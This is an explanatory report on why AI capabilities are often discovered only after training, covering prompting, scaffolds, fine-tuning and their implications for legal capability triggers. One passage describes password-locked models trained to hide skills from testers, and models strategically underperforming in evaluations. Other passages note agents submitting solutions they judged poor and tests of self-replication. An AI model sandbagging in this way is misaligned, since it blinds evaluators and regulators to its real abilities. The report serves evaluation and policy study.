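# Discovering AI capabilities only after training, and what this means for legal triggers

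## What a model's capability is, and when training ends

Large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. Developers adjust the weights automatically during training, then test the finished model to find out what it can do. The first tests often underestimate the model's abilities. People later get results that nobody had recorded when training ended by wording the instructions better, connecting the model to other software, training it a little further or giving it more computing time.

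Legislators have begun to write rules for the most capable models, and some campaigners want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Every such rule needs a trigger, the condition that makes a legal duty or prohibition apply. If the trigger is that a model has reached some dangerous level of capability, regulators cannot enforce the rule until somebody can tell that the model has reached it. Who can tell, and how early, depends on what it means for a model to have a capability and on when its training counts as over.

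### Capability as performance under stated conditions

The claim "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the conditions under which the model can pass. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) illustrate this with Kevin, an imaginary man who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Whether he gets a given vase right depends on the lighting, how long he may look and whether he may pick it up. Harding and Sharadin call these the background conditions and distinguish them from Kevin himself.

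They define a language model narrowly, as the mathematical function that takes in a list of word fragments, called tokens, and returns a score for every possible next token. The background conditions include the rule for choosing a token from those scores, the wording of the question, any hidden instructions that a company inserts before the user's message, and the software that carries out what the model writes. On this view, a model cannot take an exam until someone builds a system around it, and there are many possible systems.

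A capability is what a model can be made to do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it does by default. The conditions that matter most are the prompt (the text the model receives), the tools it may use, the scaffold (often called a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop), the computation and number of attempts it is allowed, and how much further training testers may do first.

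The budget belongs on that list because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any string of text. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that mere possibility is therefore too weak a standard, and that it is more useful to ask what a model produces within finite limits. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point with an imaginary program that picks every token at random. It would eventually produce a correct answer, but nobody would credit it with the ability. Suppose a real model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try. It will nearly always fail a test that allows one attempt, but over a hundred independent attempts its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, about 63%. Whether it "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts the user gets and on whether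 anyone can identify the right answer among them.

Published claims mostly omit these details. For *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor collected 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 21.2% of the full texts about reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether that mode was on. By their corrected estimate, 52.5% of abstracts framed their conclusions as about "AI" in general. Small omissions can add up. If nine conditions each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, and the losses are independent, 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39%, of the performance is left. They warn that independence is a simplification, since a strength in one condition can make up for a weakness in another.

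Even careful claims about capability can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes the model as able to find previously unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". This wording makes the ability conditional, but to check the claim, a reader would still need to know which tools, how much access and how many tries.

### From pre-training to later updates

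Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model learns to predict text and other data. The result, called a base model, is better at continuing a passage than at following instructions. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular points. Engineers can test a checkpoint, resume training from it or build several products on it.

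Post-training covers the later stages of training, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that score well. The boundary between pre-training and post-training is loose. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* counts as post-training "everything after the end of most of pretraining", including late passes over high-quality web text. As an example of how much can change in this phase, it reports that the team behind OLMoE Instruct, an open model, raised the model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

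METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tested the raw base model of GPT-4, the version OpenAI first released and the June 2023 update on 195 tasks, such as fixing a broken server or writing a small program. With the same simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and the June update on about 30%. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, testing only the base model would have led to a very different estimate of GPT-4's abilities.

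Developers use models internally before release, sometimes long before. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that merely possessing a powerful model creates risks, because thieves may steal its weights and employees may misuse it. Release and later updates may each happen in several steps.

GPT-6 Astra went through most of these stages in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing the model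 two days later, at first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation.

Training continued during this period, though OpenAI delayed some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it tightened security. On 28 August, six days before the release, it restarted the large run it had paused.

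"Training is finished" can therefore mean the day pre-training stops, the day the developer fixes the weights it is about to release, or the day it stops training further versions from them. For GPT-4, the first date is that of the base model, the second that of the March 2023 release, and the third that of the June update or a later one. For Astra, the third date had not arrived when customers began using the model. A law that required a test "after training" without specifying the date would let the developer choose, and METR's figures of 5% and 30% give a rough idea of how much that choice could affect the test result.

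### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance on a task, for instance by rewriting the prompt, building a better scaffold or training the model on worked examples. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test recorded and the best that could have been obtained from the same model:

elicitation gap = P<sub>best</sub> − P<sub>recorded</sub>

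Testers know the second quantity, but nobody observes the first, P<sub>best</sub>, directly. Each time someone gets a better result from the same weights, the known minimum for P<sub>best</sub> goes up, so people can measure the gap between the two only in hindsight, and usually only in part.

A cybersecurity case shows how large this gap can be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. Researchers on Project Naptime later gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The original result was therefore too low by at least 66 percentage points for a user with one attempt and 95 for a user who could retry.

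The asymmetry is partly logical. On the account that Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners, a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions in which it does the task reliably. Finding one such set proves the capability, but a failure rules out only the conditions the testers tried. To prove inability, they would have to rule out every other combination, including scaffolds that nobody has invented yet. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that outsiders with a better scaffold or more computation may exceed a developer's own figures, and recommends that developers publish those figures as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

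Harding and Sharadin reject the simple account as it stands because a model may succeed by coincidence, either because it memorised the answers or because it is doing something else that happens to give the right output. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", a word they define technically. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had met the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that a single failed question can also mislead, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answers.

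Failed tests are still informative. After OpenAI had post-trained GPT-4, METR's staff worked to raise its success rate with better tools, better prompts and a trained judge that picked the best of eight candidate actions. The rate rose from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. They took this as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has done competent fine-tuning, though they also expected that substantial room for improvement remained. A lower bound on a model's capability may be close to the true level, but testers have no principled way to tell how close.

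Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers look for the performance that a motivated bad actor could plausibly reach with a comparable amount of enhancement. This limit makes the target finite, but it also makes the answer depend on a guess about the attacker's skill and money. The paper leaves open how much effort is enough, since there will always be some way to improve the result.

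### Three things that late discovery is not

In late discovery, people learn that a model can do more than had been recorded, even though its weights have not changed. GPT-4 Turbo with its new scaffold is a clear example. Other events can look similar from the outside.

Sometimes an ability appears unexpectedly as developers scale models up. Asking a model to reason step by step, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, typically helps large models more than small ones. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) note in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that such techniques often work only once a model is big enough. A developer who trains a larger model and finds that the prompt now works has found a new ability in a new model. More thorough testing of the smaller model would not have uncovered it. If nobody tries the prompt on the larger model for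 a year, the new ability is also discovered late.

Further training can also create a new ability. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), fine-tuning sometimes brings out structure already latent in a model and sometimes teaches it something new, and both raise its score. Mathematics is a contested example. OpenMathInstruct 2 improved a model's results with up to 14.3 million training examples, which looks like teaching. The Interconnects essay argues that most of the gain came early in training, which fits the view that the skill was mostly there already. Li and Liu propose a formal criterion for telling the two apart. For a regulator, this means a test result can become outdated when the developer trains the model again, even if the first testers missed nothing.

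A model may also perform below its ability in a test, either because someone trained it to or because it does so strategically. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Roger and his co-workers (2024) trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password would have recorded the weaker model's score. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden skills in full, but this method may fail when good demonstrations are not available, for instance when the hidden skill exceeds what the human demonstrators can do. A low score on its own does not show whether a model is underperforming in this way or whether, as in ordinary cases of late discovery, testers have not yet found how to elicit the skill.

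### Two basic kinds of trigger

Lawmakers can tie a trigger to what goes into a model or to what the model can do. The usual input is training compute, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As an example, Davidson and colleagues count the FLOP used to fine-tune the model Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, with roughly 6 operations per token for each of the model's approximately 6 billion weights. This comes to about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> for the original training.

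A compute trigger is attractive because a developer can do this calculation before training starts, without any elicitation. The same example shows its weakness. The fine-tuning added about 0.1% to the total, yet the resulting model outperformed GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. A compute limit set above the original total would almost certainly have missed the change.

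A capability trigger targets the danger directly, but capability is hard to measure. OpenAI's Critical level works the same way, though it is a company rule without legal force. A model reaches the level if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which tools the model gets in the test. The standard of proof also affects when a trigger applies. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition, and on 1 September that it believed Astra did. A prohibition that required only the first, weaker finding would have applied to Astra 25 days earlier than one that required the second.

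## Prompts, tools and scaffolds around an unchanged model

The cheapest way to get more out of a finished model is to leave its weights alone and change the text it reads, the programs it can run or the software that handles its output. The gains can be very large, and one of the best documented came from adding a single sentence to the prompt.

### "Let's think step by step"

OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 did badly on problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and larger models did little better. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that much of the weakness came from how people put the question. They wrote "Let's think step by step" after each problem so that the model would produce its working. They then gave it that working back, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it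 wrote as the answer. For comparison, they asked the same questions with only the answer phrase.

The main model tested was text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, which contains word problems that need several calculations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, which contains harder school mathematics problems.

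The exact wording mattered. The team tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" gave 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing. Only phrases that led the model to write out its reasoning helped much. With eight worked examples in the prompt, each showing its reasoning, the same model reached 93.0%, compared with 78.7% for the one-sentence prompt. Later in 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* described an automated search for better wording. The phrase it found beat the one-sentence prompt by 3.3 points on MultiArith, reaching 82.0%, and by 2.3 points on GSM8K, reaching 43.0%.

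Comparisons like these depend on how hard the experimenters tried with the "before" condition. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning under one answer phrase and 54.3% under another. With step-by-step prompting, it scored 54.8% under the first phrase, a gain of 42 points, and 52.3% under the second, a loss of two. The method also did not help small models, and it slightly lowered scores on another commonsense test.

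This result came about two years after GPT-3 appeared, and the largest version of the original 2020 model also improved a great deal when Kojima's team prompted it this way. Reynolds and McDonell had come close in 2021 when they proposed the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but they treated it as a trick for one task and didn't measure it across benchmarks. When Kojima and colleagues did, the prompt scored 72.2% on MultiArith. Anyone who had tested that prompt on a standard benchmark could have found most of the gain.

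### What tools and a scaffold add

A bare language model takes in one piece of text and returns another. Davidson and colleagues list tasks this suits badly, including those with many parts, those that need trial and error, and those that take a long time. A scaffold turns the single exchange into a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of available commands, and the model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back so the model can write its next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

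The loop probably helps most by giving the model feedback. A model that can only write text has to produce a whole program without testing it. Inside a loop, it can run the program, read the error message, fix the fault and try again, so one mistake no longer ruins the rest. It can also test its assumptions. When ARC Prize, an organisation that publishes puzzle benchmarks, let GPT-6 Astra run its own code while playing simple video games, the model wrote a route-finder for a maze, then separate programs for the combat rules and the moving guards, as well as one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

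Scaffolds can also provide memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task it eventually can no longer read the early steps. To compensate, scaffolds store notes or replace old text with a summary. Davidson and colleagues describe Voyager, a system for the video game Minecraft that saved each working piece of code to a library and built later actions from earlier ones. Another system, Reflexion, had GPT-4 write down what had gone wrong in a failed attempt and included those notes in the prompt for the next attempt.

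A scaffold can also organise a search. Tree of Thoughts had a model propose several possible next steps, rate each one and explore the most promising. One test was a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24: given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A model that writes its answer from left to right has to build on its first subtraction, whereas a search can go back and try a different step. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts used over 100 times as much computation as one step-by-step answer, and part of its gain comes from making more attempts.

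Some scaffolds made new kinds of work possible. Boiko and co-workers connected several copies of GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a liquid-handling robot, and the system synthesised several chemicals. In 2023, Kinniment and co-workers built four agents to test whether models could survive and copy themselves without human help. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system, but none managed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

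### Measuring the gain in training compute

It is hard to compare a ten-point rise on a mathematics test with a ten-point rise on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues convert both into compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
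2. Measure its performance p* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Steps 1 to 3 rest on the assumption that developers trained efficiently and could not have reached the same score with less compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and someone then finds a prompt or scaffold with a gain of 5. In the domain where the enhancement works, the model performs like one trained with 5 × 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> = 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The training compute is still 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is what an inspector would find in the developer's records.

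The third step is the hardest because researchers rarely have a series of otherwise identical models to compare, so Davidson and colleagues could often only set a lower bound. Google's PaLM models came in several sizes, all trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. On GSM8K, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-weight version more than moving up to the 540-billion-weight version would have. Since 540 / 62 is about 9, the gain on that test is at least about 9.

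Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning, where an enhancement needed it, typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The compute needed to run the enhancements varied much more.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a language test; lower elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 times more |
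| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | about 10 times more |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions | over 10 on HumanEval, a coding test | none | about 80 times more |
| Toolformer, fine-tuned to use tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| A fine-tuned verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | about 200 times more |

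Prompts, tools and scaffolds leave a model's weights unchanged. GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, even though Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used roughly ten times as much training compute.

### Where the measure breaks down

A gain applies only to the tasks on which someone measured it. Toolformer's gain was only about 7 on one group of question-answering tests, and the model did not improve significantly on translation, even though it had a translation tool. A fivefold increase in training compute tends to improve a model broadly, so it is more useful than a gain of 5 from a calculator.

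The published numbers are probably also biased upward. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique works best, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when the result is favorable. Some of the larger models were also weak baselines. The biggest PaLM had too little training for its size, which exaggerates the gain from step-by-step prompting. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, the gains were smaller.

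Then there is the problem of extrapolation. Where no larger model matched the enhanced score, they fitted a curve in which performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If ten times more compute adds b points and an enhancement adds Δ points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10<sup>Δ/b</sup>

Because b is in the exponent, small errors in b cause large errors in the estimate. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with about ten times the compute, so b = 15. The LATS scaffold beat a simpler one by 39 points, which gives an estimate of 10<sup>39/15</sup>, or about 400. If the difference between the two models had been 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate of 400 very uncertain because it rests on two data points.

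The most extreme result was for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on mathematical and scientific text and that took a majority vote over many answers. The fitted gain from this combination was 1,200,000 on MATH, a set of difficult problems, and 6 on the easier GSM8K. Applied to the model in the worked example, a gain of 1.2 million would imply a training run of 2.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, far beyond any known run. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates look implausibly high and suspect that the straight line doesn't describe how performance grows. A very large gain may mean only that more training compute hardly helps on that test.

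The measure often can't be applied to scaffolds. If no model, however large, can do a task without the scaffold, C′ can't be estimated, and Davidson and colleagues leave the gain blank for many of the scaffolds they review. They also doubt that gains multiply, so two enhancements with gains of 5 each would probably give less than 25 on the same task, but they found too little data to say how much less.

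A gain of 5 or 20 is best read as a rough order of magnitude for a particular task. Even so, most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance as much as a training run several times larger would have, and the prompting methods needed no training at all.

### Two recent puzzles

More recent evidence comes from the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which ARC Prize designs to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The solver may make two attempts at each answer.

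*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that one independent researcher built around existing models, mainly GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. For each puzzle, the system collects up to 29 candidate answers from prompts that present the grids as text, as images or as a programming problem. It stops early if the first candidates agree. Three copies of a judge model each read all the candidates' reasoning in one long prompt and name a first and second choice. The two grids with the most points become the final answer.

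The system uses judges because a majority vote fails on the hardest puzzles, where most attempts often make the same mistake and the right answer is in the minority. On the public puzzles, judging solved seven more test items than voting and accounted for 13% of the total cost. On the puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, the system scored 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best plain model in ARC Prize's ranking that Land compares it with.

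The system cost $38.99 a puzzle, while *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle for GPT-5.2 on its "X-High" setting. The system therefore scored 20 points higher for about 20 times the money, and many of those points come from repeated attempts, which fall under inference-time compute. A judge also can't choose a right answer if there isn't one among the candidates, as happened on one puzzle where all 29 were wrong.

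The AI company Poetiq reported a score of 75% with its own scaffold around an unmodified GPT-5.2 X-High, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. ARC Prize had not confirmed that figure on its hidden puzzles, where Land's system scored about three points lower than on the public ones. An observer objected that the method suits ARC-AGI but may not carry over to real work.

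Builders disagree about which parts of such systems help. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to each puzzle, as the defining theme of 2025. But Land found that repeated refinement made the candidate solutions more alike and lowered the score. The lead was short-lived, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in the same month as Land's paper, scored 68.8% by itself.

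The newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline results for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize got the lower figure with its Standard harness, a minimal scaffold that it uses for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize got the higher figure with a Provider Adapter harness built on OpenAI's features. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary (compaction). The headline results also used different settings for how much the model reasons, so the rows of this table make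 a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At full reasoning effort, moving Astra from the Standard harness to the adapter raised its score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at full effort in the Standard harness. On the game runs that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Land's improvement, by contrast, required extra computation.

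OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, which puzzled staff because the same model had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of the problem to the test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning available. When staff restored it and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model on games anyone can practise on, but ARC Prize's later results with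 Astra point the same way.

Scaffolds can get too much credit for a higher score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% in the adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so its newer weights account for about 55 points of the gap and the adapter for the other 37.

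Other companies have made larger claims. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Opus 5 in the company's own scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The difference measures the scaffold's effect only if both runs used the same games, and Strands Agents has an interest in a high score because it is advertising its product.

### When a better scaffold adds nothing

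METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested whether models show longer time horizons in commercial scaffolds than in METR's own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR normally uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result. Triframe is more elaborate. Before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. Sceptics had asked whether Claude Code and Codex would reveal longer horizons, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into these coding products.

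METR compared Claude Code with ReAct as scaffolds for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe as scaffolds for GPT-5. To judge whether the differences were real, it resampled the results at random many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the results favored neither scaffold. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have done worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

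The transcripts suggest some possible reasons. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended with offers to the user, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. These products are designed for a person to check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no such person. METR also considered whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

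The experiment covered only two models, and its connections to the commercial products were rough. METR thinks small changes could improve them moderately. A version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex might also do better there, though METR doubts that it would double the horizon. The main limitation is that METR compared one competent scaffold with another, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when a tester uses a bad scaffold or none.

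Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested that directly in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, adding parts of the scaffold one by one while keeping the model, hardware and time fixed. Their agents did machine learning engineering, which means building a program that makes good predictions from a given dataset. Most of the results come from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions on the website Kaggle, where an agent can win a medal by placing high enough among the human entrants.

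The study began with a chat version in which the model received a description of the data and had to write a complete program in one response. If the program crashed, the model got the error message and another try. In the next version the model could open files, run commands and debug its own code. This change had by far the largest effect in the study, for both the strong models and the weaker Gemma 4.

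Most of the later additions did not help. Four strategies for searching through alternative programs produced nearly the same scores, and the widest gap between any two, 2.7 percentile points, was within the margin of error. A single agent that worked for the full 24 hours without an imposed search strategy won medals at a higher rate than any of the four. Three agents working in parallel had a medal rate of 52.4%, not significantly different from the 55.7% for one agent. When the three could also broadcast messages to one another, the rate fell to 33.3%.

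The simple agent, which the team named Malena, was also competitive with four published systems built for this kind of work. With the GLM 5.2 model, it won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the other systems. On a second benchmark of open research problems, Malena and a rival called AiScientist were practically tied when both ran on the Kimi K3 model, at 26.7% and 27.1%. The team acknowledges that it may have tuned its own agent better than the rivals, and it tried to reduce this risk by fixing faults in the other systems. Several of the estimates also have wide margins of error. The team considers the evidence that Malena did no worse stronger than the evidence for how much better it did.

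### Whether the gains are shrinking

In both studies, scaffolds more elaborate than a basic working loop improved strong models' results little or not at all. The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with this, because OpenAI's two settings are closer to basic equipment than to an elaborate scaffold. They let a model keep what it had already worked out. Access to a computer in MLE-bench did something similar and also had a large effect. In 2023 a complicated search scaffold could lift GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on a coding test, but by 2026 there was little published evidence of that kind of advantage, at least for software work.

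Brilliantov and colleagues offer a plausible reason why elaborate scaffolds now add little. Developers train models to use tools and work in long sessions, so the models have learned the planning and error-checking that scaffolds once supplied. Two of their results fit this explanation. Gemma 4, the weakest model in the comparison, was the only one that did better on average with a more elaborate system, though the margins of error overlapped. The finished versions of DeepSeek's V4 models also gained more from access to a computer than the preview versions did, which suggests that later training makes basic tools more useful even as it makes elaborate ones redundant. They also cite a study of 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds that found no significant improvement when the model stayed the same. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 had already given a hint that returns from scaffolding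 are small after good fine-tuning.

A contest entry supports the same conclusion with a less capable model. ARC Prize reports that one of the three winners of a 2026 milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 built scaffolding around an open model but had its best run with all of the scaffolding switched off.

This evidence comes mostly from programming and machine learning, where developers have trained their models hardest and a computer can check the answer. The findings may not hold in fields where models have had less of that training, possibly including laboratory biology, where a scaffold might still supply something the weights lack. None of these studies tested laboratory biology. Even on a problem the whole industry was watching, Land's system scored 19 points above the best plain model in early 2026, though it took heavy spending to do so.

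Mistakes in the basic setup have become a greater practical risk in a first safety test. A tester who leaves out an elaborate search procedure will probably lose little with a strong model, but one who unknowingly discards the model's reasoning between steps can get 13% where 38% was possible, as happened with Sol. The developer is most likely to know which settings the model expects. Outsiders can also discover how to get more out of a model. Land worked alone without access to any model's weights, and his system added nothing to the training compute of the models it used.

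## Further training of a finished model

Further training changes a model's weights and can make a model that is nearly useless at a task fairly good at it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this long after the developer has stopped training. People disagree about whether further training reveals a capability the old model already had or creates a new model, and the answer depends partly on how the training works.

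### What the training changes

In supervised fine-tuning, people collect prompts paired with good responses, called demonstrations. A training program runs each demonstration through the model, reads off how probable the model made each token, and calculates which way to shift every weight so that those tokens become more probable. It moves the weights a tiny distance in that direction and goes on to the next batch. Li and Liu write the quantity that this process pushes down as

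loss = −E[log p<sub>θ</sub>(y|x)]

where x is a prompt, y is the demonstrated response, p<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that response, and E is the average over all demonstrations. The formula is the same wherever the demonstrations come from. Human experts can write them, but a stronger model or a search program can also produce them, and the trained model may then pick up behaviour it would never have shown by itself.

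Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score what the model produces. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions with a search tool. They used 200 questions and repeated four steps:

1. The model makes eight separate attempts at a question, with up to five rounds of searching in each.
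2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm shifts the weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.
4. A penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point, holds the shift back.

Nobody shows the model a good search or points out where its reasoning went wrong. If all eight attempts fail, they all earn 0, so none is better than the average and the model learns almost nothing from the question. This kind of training therefore depends on the model already succeeding occasionally.

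Further training doesn't have to change every weight. Zhai and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set added alongside them. The effect inside the model can also be narrow. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a model with 1.5 billion weights through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Using a tool that splits the model's internal activity into interpretable patterns called features, they found that only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers before the output. Features for things like arithmetic signs and breaks between steps grew stronger, while those for the objects and units in the problem grew weaker.

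They then added the strengthened features directly to the activity of the original model, without any training. Its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Most of this gain came from better formatting, because the grader accepted only answers in a set format, which the original model often didn't use. After another 2,000 steps of training, the share of correct answers in any format also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Leading developers train much larger models for much longer, so the balance between formatting and reasoning gains may be different in their models.

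### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu distinguish between training that makes already reachable behaviour reliable (elicitation) and training that extends what the model can reach (creation). A behaviour is within reach if the model can produce it in practice with limited attempts, search and training. They call the set of such behaviours the model's accessible support. They argue that the common descriptions of supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery don't establish what a model gained.

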